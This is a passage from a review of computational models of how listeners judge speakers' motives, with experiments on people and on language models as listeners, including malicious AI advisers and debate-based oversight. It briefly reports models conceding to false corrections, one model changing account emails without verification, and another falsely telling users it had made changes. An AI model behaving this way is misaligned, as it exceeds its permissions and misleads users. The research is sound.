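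A simplified example shows why. A drug is equally likely to be good, helping 80% of patients, or bad, helping 20%. An investigator treats groups of five patients and truthfully describes one patient from each group. She may pick that patient at random or describe one who improved whenever there is one. Even if the drug is bad, 67% of groups contain at least one patient who improved. The credulous listener assumes that she picks at random, while the vigilant listener gives each method a starting weight of 0.5. The table shows how strongly each listener believes that the drug is good after typical sets of reports.

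| Investigator and drug | Reports of improvement | Credulous listener | Vigilant listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random, good drug | 8 of 10 | above 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Picks at random, good drug | 80 of 100 | above 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Picks successes, bad drug | 7 of 10 | above 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Picks successes, bad drug | 67 of 100 | above 0.99 | 0.01 |

As reports accumulate, the credulous listener becomes increasingly certain of the wrong answer. The vigilant listener learns from the failures, because an investigator who picks successes would almost never have to report one if the drug were good. Each reported failure therefore suggests either that she is picking at random or that the drug is bad. His vigilance protects him, but it also makes him learn slowly from an honest investigator, whose first ten reports raise his belief only to 0.60.

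*The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) formalises a similar correction without probabilities. The historian Baruch Halpern reads Assyrian royal annals by asking what is the least a king could have done to support his boast. A king who claimed to have conquered Egypt might only have raided a border station. The method works because kings exaggerated real events and could not contradict what their audience already knew.

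People may be less capable than the simulated vigilant listener. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had people guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues given by providers with different intentions. They report limits in how well people reason from both random and deliberately misleading clues.

### Too many reasons

A speaker who gives more reasons than a conclusion needs can also arouse suspicion, even if all the reasons are good. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues argue in *The lady doth protest too much!* that giving reasons takes effort, so speakers save them for listeners who might disagree. A listener who hears an elaborate defence of something ordinary may therefore infer that the speaker expected him to object.

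In their model, the listener's opinion of an action is a bell curve over how good the action might be. The speaker wants him to believe that its goodness $v$ is above a threshold $\theta$, and she weighs that against the cost of speaking. Writing $\pi$ for the opinion she expects him to have, the utility of saying $u$ is:

$$U(u; \theta, \pi) = \ln P_{L_0}(v \geq \theta \mid u, \pi) - \text{cost}(u)$$

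With the settings from Pulapura and colleagues' simulations, a speaker gives her reasons 21% of the time if she expects an opinion centred on 5, well above the threshold of 3, and 79% of the time if she expects one centred on −3. After hearing her reasons, a listener who had thought these two expectations equally likely would put the probability that she expected the unfavourable opinion at 0.79.

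The listener then combines his own opinion with the one he thinks she expected. Her reasons alone would raise the centre of his opinion from 5 to 7. But if he adopts the unfavourable opinion she seemed to expect, the same reasons raise it only from −3 to −1, and he ends up thinking less of the action than before she spoke. Adopting that opinion makes sense if he learns from her expectation that there are objections he had not considered, but not if she is merely nervous.

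Pulapura and colleagues tested the model with 60 people, who read text messages in which one character told another about something she had done. She gave either four reasons or none, and the action was either trivial, such as ordering a takeaway, or important, such as moving to a new flat. Participants rated how favourably she had expected the other character to feel, and how favourably he would feel now.

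For trivial actions, giving reasons roughly halved the odds of a higher rating on the first question, so participants inferred that the speaker had expected disagreement. This effect disappeared for important actions. On the second question, reasons improved the ratings of important actions and had no clear effect on trivial ones. Reasons never clearly lowered ratings on this question, so the experiment supports the inference about the speaker but not the prediction that good reasons can backfire. For trivial actions, suspicion may have cancelled out the reasons' force, as Pulapura and colleagues suggest, or the reasons, such as four for ordering a takeaway, may have had little force to begin with.

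The comparison between trivial and important actions is also confounded by whether the speaker was asked for her reasons. The other character prompted her for them in the conversations about important actions, but she volunteered them in the conversations about trivial ones. People may be suspicious of explanations that nobody asked for, regardless of how important the action is.

### Where the reasoning stops

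A listener could reason about a speaker who is reasoning about the listener, and so on indefinitely. Models based on the Rational Speech Act framework, including Barnett and colleagues' main model, end this recursion at a literal listener. In Pulapura and colleagues' version, the literal listener weighs the speaker's reasons without asking why the speaker gave them. Morris and Sobel do not start from a literal listener and look for an equilibrium instead.

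The choice can change the predictions completely. In the example of Morris's model above, suppose an unbiased adviser cares 20 times as much about the second matter as about the first, while partisans still care equally about both. The table starts with advisers who have not yet thought about their reputations, then moves up through further steps of reasoning.

| What the listener expects on the first matter | Meaning of a yes | Meaning of a no |
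|---|---|---|
| Unbiased advisers tell the truth, partisans say yes | Probably a partisan, and the answer is yes with probability 0.58 | Certainly unbiased, and the answer is yes with probability 0.25 |
| Unbiased advisers say no to protect their reputation, partisans say yes | Certainly a partisan, and nothing about the answer | Certainly unbiased, and nothing about the answer |
| Partisans copy them, and everyone says no | Nobody says it | Nothing about the adviser or the answer |

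A listener who stops at the first row learns something about both the adviser and the matter. At the second row he learns only about the adviser, and at the third he learns nothing. If real advisers consider their reputations and the listener does not take this into account, he will treat a "no" as good evidence when it is worthless.

In Pulapura and colleagues' model, the speaker does not reason far enough about the listener. She assumes the listener will only weigh her reasons, so she does not foresee that giving them will make her look defensive. A speaker who did foresee this might withhold some of them. The right depth of reasoning may also vary with the speaker, since Mayn and colleagues found that people interpret the same message differently depending on how well they think the speaker can reason.

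A vigilant listener has the same weakness when the speaker expects vigilance. Suppose the investigator with the bad drug treats ten patients in each group instead of five, so that 89% of groups include someone who improved. She knows that too few failures would look suspicious and too many would count against the drug, so she reports improvement in 80 groups out of 100, as if she were picking at random from patients on a good drug. The vigilant listener, who considers only random picking and always picking successes, becomes 98% sure that the drug is good. Conradie and colleagues compare such a speaker to a stage magician who lets the audience think they have seen how he cheats, so that they miss the real trick.

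The listener can add this imitator to his list of types. If he gives the three types of investigator equal weights, he is only 66% sure that the drug is good after the same 100 reports. He would be no more sure if the same reports came from an honest investigator with a good drug.

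## Recommendations from people with something to gain

An investigator can imitate an honest colleague only if nobody knows who pays her, but in everyday life the listener often knows what the speaker stands to gain. Someone recommending a credit card to a friend may mention that she earns $100 if he signs up, and a patient can look up which drug companies pay his doctor. The listener then has to combine the speaker's incentive with how much he thinks she cares about him.

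Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, proposed a model of how he should do this. They fitted it to two larger experiments in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). One of their examples is a juror who hears a defendant and an eyewitness. The defendant gains from an acquittal whether or not he is guilty, while the eyewitness has little at stake, so the same words should count for more from the eyewitness.

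### A speaker with two payoffs

Suppose the listener takes an action $a$, such as signing up for the card. He receives a reward $R_L(a)$ and the speaker receives $R_S(a)$. The speaker cares about a weighted average of the two:

$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is her benevolence, which runs continuously from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). She chooses what to say by predicting what a literal listener would do after hearing it. If $\pi_{L_0}(a \mid u)$ is the probability that he takes action $a$ after utterance $u$, and $\beta_S$ sets how reliably she picks her best option, then:

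$$P_S(u \mid R_S, R_L, \lambda) \propto \exp\Big(\beta_S \sum_a \pi_{L_0}(a \mid u)\, R_{\text{joint}}(a)\Big)$$

The vigilant listener, a pragmatic listener in the sense used so far, works backwards from the utterance to his own reward. If he is unsure of her incentive or her benevolence, he sums over the possibilities:

$$P_{L_1}(R_L \mid u) \propto P(R_L) \sum_{R_S,\,\lambda} P_S(u \mid R_S, R_L, \lambda)\, P(R_S)\, P(\lambda)$$

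Benevolence is a continuous speaker type, like the balance between informing and flattering in the haircut example. But a selfish speaker's behaviour also depends on who pays her. When $\lambda$ is 0, she is a partisan if she earns a commission on one option, and a random speaker if she earns nothing from any option. No value of $\lambda$ makes her an inverting speaker, because at worst she is indifferent to the listener. The model also assumes that she knows what is good for him, so it covers only vigilance about motives, whereas Shafto and colleagues' model of children's trust also allowed for ignorance.

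### How a commission explains a recommendation away

Suppose a broker recommends one of two funds, and each is equally likely to be the better one for her client. The better fund is worth 1 to him and the other 0. A commission on the fund she recommends would be worth 1 to her, and the other fund never pays one. If a literal client would always follow her advice and $\beta_S$ is 5, the probability that she recommends this fund is:

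$$P(\text{recommend}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5\,[\pm\lambda + (1-\lambda)c]}}$$

The sign is plus if the fund is the better one and minus if it is the worse one, and $c$ is 1 if there is a commission and 0 otherwise. A broker with a benevolence of 0.3 who earns no commission recommends the fund 82% of the time when it is better and 18% when it is worse. With a commission, those figures become 99% and 88%, so her recommendation is very weak evidence that the fund is the better one.

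The table gives the client's belief, after she recommends the fund, that it is the better one. In the second column, he thinks there is an even chance of a commission.

| Benevolence | Commission unknown | No commission | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Before the adviser recommended the fund, learning about her commission would not have changed the client's opinion of it. After the recommendation, learning about the commission lowers his belief that the fund is good, because the commission is another possible reason for her to recommend it. Statisticians call this explaining away. Oktar and colleagues compare it to seeing water on a window and then noticing that the sprinkler is on, which makes rain less likely even if someone switches the sprinkler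 on at random.

A commission only slightly reduces the credibility of a broker with a benevolence of 0.8, because she would seldom recommend the worse fund for money. It doesn't reduce the credibility of a purely selfish broker at all, because her advice was worthless even without it. Speakers between these two lose the most credibility.

In this example, belief never falls below 0.50 because even the worst broker is at least as likely to recommend a good fund as a bad one. People can be more suspicious. In the 2024 study, a pilot with 77 participants, ratings of a credit card fell below neutral when a stranger recommended it. Oktar and colleagues suggest that participants considered that the card might be bad for them, a possibility the simulations did not allow. Someone might also reason that a company willing to pay $1,000 for a new customer probably has a poor card. The commission would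 then be evidence about the card even without a recommendation, and the listener would need a joint prior over the two payoffs.

### Four informants and four bonuses

The pilot used only the credit card scenario, and Oktar and colleagues did not fit the model to its data. They found weak evidence for the predicted interaction, in which a bonus hurts a person's credibility less when participants consider that person altruistic.

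The first experiment in the 2025 paper had 626 participants in the United States, each of whom judged 16 recommendations in one of three scenarios. In the credit card scenario, a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommended a card and stood to earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. In the other scenarios, an estate agent recommended a house or a doctor prescribed a drug. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the scenarios for language models. In this version, the agents and doctors ranged from someone found online to the listener's mother.

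For each combination, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the option was much better for them than the alternatives. They then used sliders to rate how much each informant cared about them and how good each bonus would be. These ratings set the model's values of $\lambda$ and $R_S$, so its predictions differed between participants. Oktar and colleagues compared the agreement ratings with the model's probability that the recommended option was worth 1 and the alternative 0.

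They also fitted three parameters to the answers. Two set how consistently the speaker and the literal listener choose their best options. The third, $\kappa$, replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda^\kappa$, in case people use the benevolence slider unevenly. With $\kappa$ at 2, for example, a rating of 0.5 would count as 0.25.

As the model predicts, participants thought better of an option when a more benevolent person recommended it and worse of it when that person earned a larger bonus. The bonus also mattered less when the person was more benevolent. Across the 16 combinations, the correlation between the model's average prediction and participants' average answer was 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for medicine.

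### A subtraction that does almost as well

Oktar and colleagues then tried a much simpler rule, in which the listener subtracts the speaker's incentive from her benevolence:

$$P(\text{recommended option is better}) \approx \lambda - R_S$$

The simple subtraction rule scored 659 points better than the Bayesian model on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a penalty of two points per parameter. The rule scored 31,772 and the Bayesian model 32,432, where lower is better.

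This advantage is small when spread over roughly 10,000 answers. On average, each answer was about 3% more probable under the subtraction than under the Bayesian model. The two accounts explained almost the same share of the variance (31.9% for the subtraction and 31.7% for the Bayesian model), and their predictions correlated at 0.85. Still, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the Bayesian model as an overall description of the answers.

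The Bayesian model did better on the interaction. Under the subtraction, a $100 bonus lowers a stranger's credibility and a romantic partner's credibility by the same amount. To test this, Oktar and colleagues computed how much each participant's rating changed from one bonus to another. The Bayesian model predicted those changes better than the subtraction did, by 182 points. This analysis was exploratory, meaning they had not registered it in advance.

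Subtraction is a rather weak alternative to test against on this point. Oktar and colleagues connect it with a tradition of algebraic models of credibility and cite *Combining information from sources that vary in credibility* (Birnbaum, Wong and Wong, 1976). But the experiments in that paper showed that credibility multiplies the effect of what a source says. Students estimated the value of used cars from a published guide price and a friend's opinion. When the guide price was $350 and the friend said $700, their average estimates were $449, $525 or $592, depending on how much the friend knew about cars. The guide price also mattered less when the friend was more expert, which ruled out simple addition.

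Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, studied motives by describing the source as a friend of a car's buyer or seller. The source's bias affected judgments more when the source was an expert. In their account, which does not use Bayes' rule, people correct the source's estimate for bias and then average it with the other information, so a correction to an expert's estimate carries more weight.

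A stronger competing model in this tradition would let benevolence reduce the effect of the incentive, for instance by subtracting $(1-\lambda)R_S$ instead of $R_S$. For a full-sized bonus, the deduction would then be 0.7 for a speaker with a benevolence of 0.3, but only 0.2 for a speaker with a benevolence of 0.8. This rule already includes the interaction between benevolence and incentive, so the analysis of rating changes cannot show that people did more than follow it.

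### When both sides gain

In the first experiment, a large bonus for the speaker was unrelated to how good the option was. Oktar and colleagues linked the two in the second experiment, which had 555 participants. The person recommending the card now split the referral bonus equally with the person signing up. Houses with high commissions were urgent sales at steep discounts, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients.

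To represent the link, they added a correlation parameter $\rho$ to the listener's prior. When it is zero or positive, and the speaker's reward is $x$:

$$P(R_L = 1 \mid R_S = x) = \frac{1-\rho}{2} + \rho x$$

When $\rho$ is 0, the payoffs are independent, and when it is 1, what is good for the speaker is always good for the listener. For negative values, $|\rho|$ replaces $\rho$ and $1-x$ replaces $x$, so that the speaker's gain suggests the listener's loss. Participants had rated how certain they were that a large bonus for the speaker would benefit them. Oktar and colleagues fitted two values of $\rho$ in each scenario, a low one for the less certain participants and a high one for the more certain, which added two parameters.

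Larger incentives now raised participants' ratings. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average answers in all three scenarios, and its AIC was 411 points better than the subtraction model's. The subtraction model predicted the effect in the wrong direction, and its correlations with the average answers were −0.59 for credit cards, −0.21 for houses and −0.49 for medicine.

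Participants read a summary explaining the link, answered a question about it, learned whether they were right, and read another explanation before answering again. Oktar and colleagues excluded 83 people, about one in nine participants, who still did not understand that the payoffs rose together. They had registered this rule in advance, and it suits a test of how people respond to a reward structure they understand. But it removed the people most likely to keep discounting paid advice, so the results probably overstate how readily a general audience would adjust.

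Oktar and colleagues conclude that incentives increased trust when the payoffs were shared. But people rated the option more highly, which need not mean that they trusted the speaker more. A card that pays the new customer half of a $1,000 bonus is a better card whoever recommends it. The next table uses the broker example again, with a $\rho$ of 0.5. Before she speaks, the client believes the fund is the better one with probability 0.25 if it pays no commission and 0.75 if it does.

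| Benevolence | Belief, no commission | Belief, commission | Effect of her advice on the odds, no commission | Effect of her advice on the odds, commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | none | none |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.77 | × 4.5 | × 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | × 55 | × 21 |

Belief in the fund rises with the commission in every row, including the one where her advice is worthless. Her advice is still less informative when she earns a commission, as before, and the whole increase comes from the commission being evidence about the fund. To test whether people trusted the speaker more, an experiment would also have to ask them about cards that had shared bonuses but that nobody had recommended.

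In the credit card scenario, larger bonuses raised ratings more when the informant was closer to the participant. The model did not predict this result, which hints at a real change in trust. Oktar and colleagues suggest that people may be more confident that a friend or partner is telling the truth about how the bonus works.

### What sixteen averages can show

Many other models would do nearly as well as the Bayesian model, whose correlations were 0.94 to 0.99. Any model in which belief rises with benevolence and falls with the incentive will put the 16 averages of the first experiment in roughly the right order. Suppose the broker example has four levels of benevolence (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and four sizes of commission (0, one third, two thirds and 1), with independent payoffs. With the best choice of scores, a rule that simply adds a fixed score for the speaker to a fixed score for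 the commission, with no interaction, correlates at 0.97 with the Bayesian predictions. A correlation also does not measure whether the predictions are too high overall or too spread out, and the fitted parameters gave the model some freedom to match the pattern.

Averaging also hides differences between people, as it did in Franke and Degen's reference games. The model's correlation with individuals' answers averaged 0.60 in the first experiment, with a median of 0.74, and was positive for 85% of people. In the second, it averaged 0.41 and was positive for 78%. Oktar and colleagues note that individual answers are always noisier than averages, and that people may base a judgment on a few imagined possibilities instead of the full calculation.

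Low correlations can come from noise or from people following some other rule. In the second experiment, the answers of 35% of participants correlated positively with the subtraction rule's predictions, even after the exclusions. This group overlaps with the participants whose answers correlated with the Bayesian model, because both accounts predict higher ratings for more benevolent informants. A model with population weights, like the ones fitted to the reference games, could estimate how many people followed each rule. Oktar and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone, so their results show that the Bayesian model describes the group's average response well, but not how many people it describes.

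### One calculation or two rules of thumb

The second experiment rules out a listener who always subtracts the incentive, but not one who subtracts it when the speaker's gain is unrelated to the listener's and adds it when they share the gain. Oktar and colleagues acknowledge that adding the incentive would fit the second experiment well and that people may switch between rules to suit the situation, but they argue that switching would work only to the extent that it approximates their model. On this view, the model describes the problem people are solving, and the rules of thumb are one way to solve it.

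The reply is reasonable, but it gives up some of the original claim. The opening question of the 2025 paper is whether people combine intentions and incentives by rational inference or by simple heuristics, and a listener who switches between two heuristics is still using heuristics. The listener also has to work out which heuristic applies, and in the second experiment the instructions already specified which one.

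A weak link between the payoffs would make a better test, because the Bayesian model then predicts that a commission raises belief for some brokers and lowers it for others. With a $\rho$ of 0.3, a commission raises belief in a purely selfish broker's fund from 0.35 to 0.65, since her advice carries no information and the commission is a mildly good sign. For a broker with a benevolence of 0.4, it lowers belief from 0.80 to 0.72, because the commission makes her advice less informative and this outweighs the good sign. A listener who picks one rule for the situation would change their belief in the same direction for both brokers.

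### Benevolence by questionnaire

Participants rated how benevolent they thought each informant was, and the model used those ratings as inputs. The experiments therefore test how people combine an opinion of the speaker with knowledge of her incentive, but not how they form that opinion. Participants also gave the ratings after judging the recommendations. Someone who had just discounted a neighbour's advice may have rated the neighbour as more selfish to be consistent, which would make the model fit better than it should.

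Closeness may indicate knowledge as well as benevolence. A romantic partner probably knows more than a stranger about what the listener needs, but the model cannot represent that difference. If people trust a partner's advice partly for this reason, that part of their trust will appear in the fitted model as belief in the partner's good intentions.

In principle, a listener could learn $\lambda$ from a speaker's record, as the players in the lottery game learned whether their adviser was helping. Suppose a client thinks his broker's benevolence is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8, the payoffs are independent, and she recommends a fund that pays her a commission. If it turns out to be the better fund, he learns nothing about her, because either kind of broker would almost certainly have recommended it. If it turns out to be the worse one, the probability he assigns to the more benevolent kind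 falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If she instead steers him away from a worse fund that would have paid her, that probability rises to 0.89.

The participants had no such record, and none of the cards, houses or drugs was actually good or bad. Their answers can show whether they discounted advice in line with their own opinions of people, but not whether those opinions were right. A patient who rates his doctor's benevolence at 0.8 when it is really 0.3 will hardly react to news of a drug company's payment, and will trust the prescription far more than he should.

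## Language models as listeners

A language model is a listener when a user asks it whether to act on someone else's recommendation, or when it browses the web and reads advertisements on the user's behalf. Wu and colleagues tested how language models treat speakers who have something to gain, using Oktar and colleagues' model of benevolence and incentives as the benchmark. Their three experiments began with a number game and ended with real advertisements.

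### Advice and overheard answers

In the game, adapted from Watson and Morgan, two players look at images of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more there are of one colour than the other. The first player gets easy images, and the second gets hard ones with the same answers. After guessing, the second player sees a number from the first player and may revise their guess. The number is either deliberate advice or the first player's actual answer, which the second player has "spied". In the competitive version, only the player with more correct answers earns a reward, so the first player has a reason to give bad advice.

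GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each playing both parts, moved further towards spied answers than towards advice, and further when the rewards were cooperative. People show the same pattern, moving on average 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they moved more than 60% of the way in three of the four cases. Advice should count for less than spied answers, but how much less depends on how often the first player misleads.

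### Sixteen recommendations and ten models

The second experiment reused the human study's 16 combinations of speaker and incentive. Each language model rated the recommended option, how much the speaker gained and how much it trusted the speaker. Wu and colleagues put the gain and trust ratings into the Bayesian model and correlated its output with the option ratings. A high correlation therefore means that a language model's option ratings are consistent with its ratings of the speakers, whether or not it rated the speakers accurately.

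| Language model | Correlation with the Bayesian model | Correlation with human answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

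The smallest models did badly, and so did DeepSeek-R1, one of three "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Its correlation was 0.79 when it played the buyer and −0.14 when it advised a user. Developers have since replaced all ten models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The high correlations call for the same caution as the human ones, because a simple additive rule would do nearly as well.

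### Sponsored videos

In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand and product names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B read each transcript and rated the product's quality, the channel's gain from the deal and the channel's trustworthiness. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlations with the Bayesian model ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

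Wu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to distraction, because a real advertisement contains much besides the speaker's motives. When they added an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, the correlation rose in all 12 combinations, significantly in eight, but never exceeded 0.31. With this instruction, the fit was also better for the shortest quarter of transcripts than for the longest. This comparison is less reliable because six of its 24 correlations are zero to at least 14 decimal places. Real ratings almost never produce such values, so the fitted model's predictions probably did not vary in those cases.

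The design may explain some of the drop too. In the vignettes, a model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, so it could compare a stranger earning $1,000 with a friend earning nothing. It rated each video separately, and the incentives probably differed less because every channel had a sponsor. An advertisement may also contain useful facts about the product, which a good listener should consider but the Bayesian model leaves out. A low correlation therefore does not show that the language models were gullible.

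### Agents with good and bad advisers

Tasks with a right answer avoid this problem. In the February version of *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026), one language model played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, while another advised it. The adviser had the solution and instructions either to help or to mislead. Grok 4 Fast solved 98% of puzzles alone but only about 24% under misleading advice, a figure inferred from its score in that condition. GPT-5 solved every puzzle alone and about 88% under misleading advice. Skill at a task is therefore a poor guide to how well a model resists bad advice about it.

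An October revision tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, on more practical tasks. The models had to find a safe download link, choose the best of several online deals, or pick the safest of four proposed changes to a program. They succeeded 71% of the time alone, 91% with a helpful adviser and 31% with a malicious one. The samples were small, especially for the download task.

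The models could tell good actions from bad ones. Their estimates of the value of the recommended action averaged +0.54 when the adviser was helpful and −0.47 when the adviser was malicious. Yet they often took the bad action anyway. Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies: a prompt warning that the adviser might be malicious, and a "vigilance harness" that used the model's value estimates and a measure of how well the model did unaided. The last column of the table averages the first two, as if half of all advisers were malicious.

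| Condition | Success with a malicious adviser | Success with a helpful adviser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Adviser, no remedy | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Adviser and warning | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Adviser and harness | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The harness more than doubles success with malicious advisers, but it also removes most of the benefit of good advice. With an even mix of advisers, the models do about as well with the harness as they would with no adviser. A listener who followed every helpful adviser and ignored every malicious one would average 0.81. The models do better without the harness if more than about 68% of advisers are helpful.

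The harness's performance also depends heavily on the figure used for unaided ability. When that figure was 0.2, far below the true rate, success under malicious advice fell to 1%.

### Corrections and false corrections

A user who disputes a model's answer may be correcting an error or introducing one. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested seven models on questions they answered consistently, either correctly or with the same mistake each time. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook, which was real if the user was right and invented otherwise.

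Basta and colleagues analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to distinguish two situations from a general readiness to say yes. Let $H$ be the share of challenges the model concedes when the user is right, and $F$ the share it concedes when the user is wrong. With $z$ as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the two measures are:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

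A higher $d'$ means better discrimination. A negative $c$ means the model is biased toward conceding, and a positive $c$ means it is biased against conceding. The next table gives the results when the user cited a textbook. Its last column shows the share of concessions that would go to users who are right if right and wrong users were equally common.

| Language model | Concedes when user is right | Concedes when user is wrong | $d'$ | $c$ | Concessions to users who are right |
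|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 70% | 14% | 1.58 | 0.28 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 14% | 1.50 | 0.32 | 83% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 91% | 81% | 0.44 | −1.08 | 53% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 86% | 74% | 0.43 | −0.85 | 54% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 86% | 78% | 0.32 | −0.93 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93% | 97% | −0.45 | −1.66 | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | unreliable | unreliable | 51% |

Ministral 3 8B accepted more valid corrections than GPT-6 Luna, but only because it accepted nearly every correction, valid or not. Compared with plain disagreement, a citation made five of the seven models more likely to concede and four of them worse at telling valid corrections from invalid ones. More forceful wording had little effect, though the GPT-6 models conceded less often to stronger statements. The two GPT-6 models were the most recent in the study, while Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 belong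 to older generations.

Basta and colleagues then instructed three of the models to change an answer only if a fresh check or a sound argument supported the change. When the user claimed expertise, the instruction reduced how often GPT-6 Luna conceded to wrong users from 7% to 1%, but it also reduced how often the model conceded to right users from 61% to 32%. The instruction therefore prevents about 6 errors for every 100 wrong users and loses about 29 corrections for every 100 right ones, so it helps only if wrong users outnumber right ones by nearly five to one. For Llama, which had conceded to almost everyone, the same instruction would help even if right and wrong users were equally common.

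In a mixture model, extra scepticism means a lower starting weight on reliable speakers. This makes the listener less willing to accept any claim, much as a higher $c$ does. The listener can discriminate between true and false claims only if it finds something in the message that a reliable speaker would be more likely to say. Otherwise, a sceptical listener rejects true and false claims alike, and its trust is calibrated only if the lower weight matches how often speakers are right.

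The values of $d'$ also have limitations, because the questions a model gets right may differ in difficulty from those it gets wrong, and a model may recognise a real textbook from its training.

In a second study, the models acted as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after the system had confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models, including Llama and DeepSeek, never broke this rule. Ministral 3 3B broke it in 58 of 672 conversations without valid verification, and in 45 of those 58 the user had claimed authority. Ministral 3 8B refused half of the verified users and falsely told a fifth of them that it had made changes. Because the agents could rely on the system's report, they did not have to judge users' honesty from their words alone.

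### A reader with a setting for speaker type

One version of Madhyastha's framework, described earlier, uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to simulate a reader of political claims. It has a speaker-type parameter that can be set to honest, deceptive or general, which is meant to let the framework represent uncooperative speakers. This parameter is the closest any of these systems comes to the speaker types of a mixture model.

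Madhyastha tested the whole system on 50 fact-checked claims from a collection called LIAR. Given a random true claim and a random false one, the system assigns higher belief to the true one 87% of the time, compared with 70% for a version based on word lists and speaker records. The average belief was 0.52 for true claims and 0.28 for false ones. But the two versions differ in several ways, and Madhyastha did not compare the system with and without the speaker types, so the speaker types may not have contributed to the improvement. Both percentages are also imprecise because the test used only 50 claims.

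A larger test used the version without a language model and varied how many steps the reader takes in reasoning about the speaker. On 427 claims that reported someone else's statement, the average distance between belief and truth was 0.45 with no steps, 0.51 with one and 0.34 with two. Giving every claim a belief of 0.5 would produce an average distance of 0.50, slightly better than the one-step reader. Madhyastha explains that the one-step reader treats the fact that someone made the claim as mild evidence for it, while the two-step reader also takes into account why the speaker would make it.

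### An adviser who is right half the time

In some experiments, researchers decide at random whether an AI adviser will be honest. They assign it one of two answers to argue for, and the assigned answer is correct half of the time. This design, called consultancy, is a baseline for debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Researchers use both designs to study how people, or weaker models, could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

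In the terms used here, the adviser is either an honest speaker or an inverting one, and the correct speaker weight is 0.5 by design. The judge therefore learns nothing from which answer she chooses, and only the quality of her arguments should change his mind. Because she is honest exactly when her answer is right, his final belief in her answer is also his updated weight on her honesty.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the early results. Michael and colleagues introduced the consultancy baseline in 2023. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants, which made the judges less accurate. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges and added a version where the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

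In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested human judges on claims about COVID-19. The judges could question a consultant, GPT-4o (since superseded), over three rounds. In 448 sessions, their accuracy went from 61.4% before the consultation to 60.0% after it. In a matching set of debates, it rose from 63.2% to 70.1%.

| Consultant's answer | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judges who ended on the consultant's side |
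|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same | 135 | 90% |
| Right | Different | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Same | 90 | 81% |
| Wrong | Different | 140 | 51% |

The judges sided with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong, a $d'$ of about 0.67. They could partly tell good arguments from bad ones, but they were too easily persuaded. Half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it.

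Their confidence was also poorly calibrated. The Brier score is the average squared distance between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Some of the error may come from the 0-to-100 confidence scale. A judge who was unsure might have chosen a number near 0, which would count as near certainty that his answer was wrong.

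Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a stronger consultant, Claude Opus 4.5, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technological developments. The non-experts' accuracy did not change significantly with consultancy (51.25% before, 48.75% after), but debate raised it from 41.3% to 57.6%. When language models judged debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite significant.

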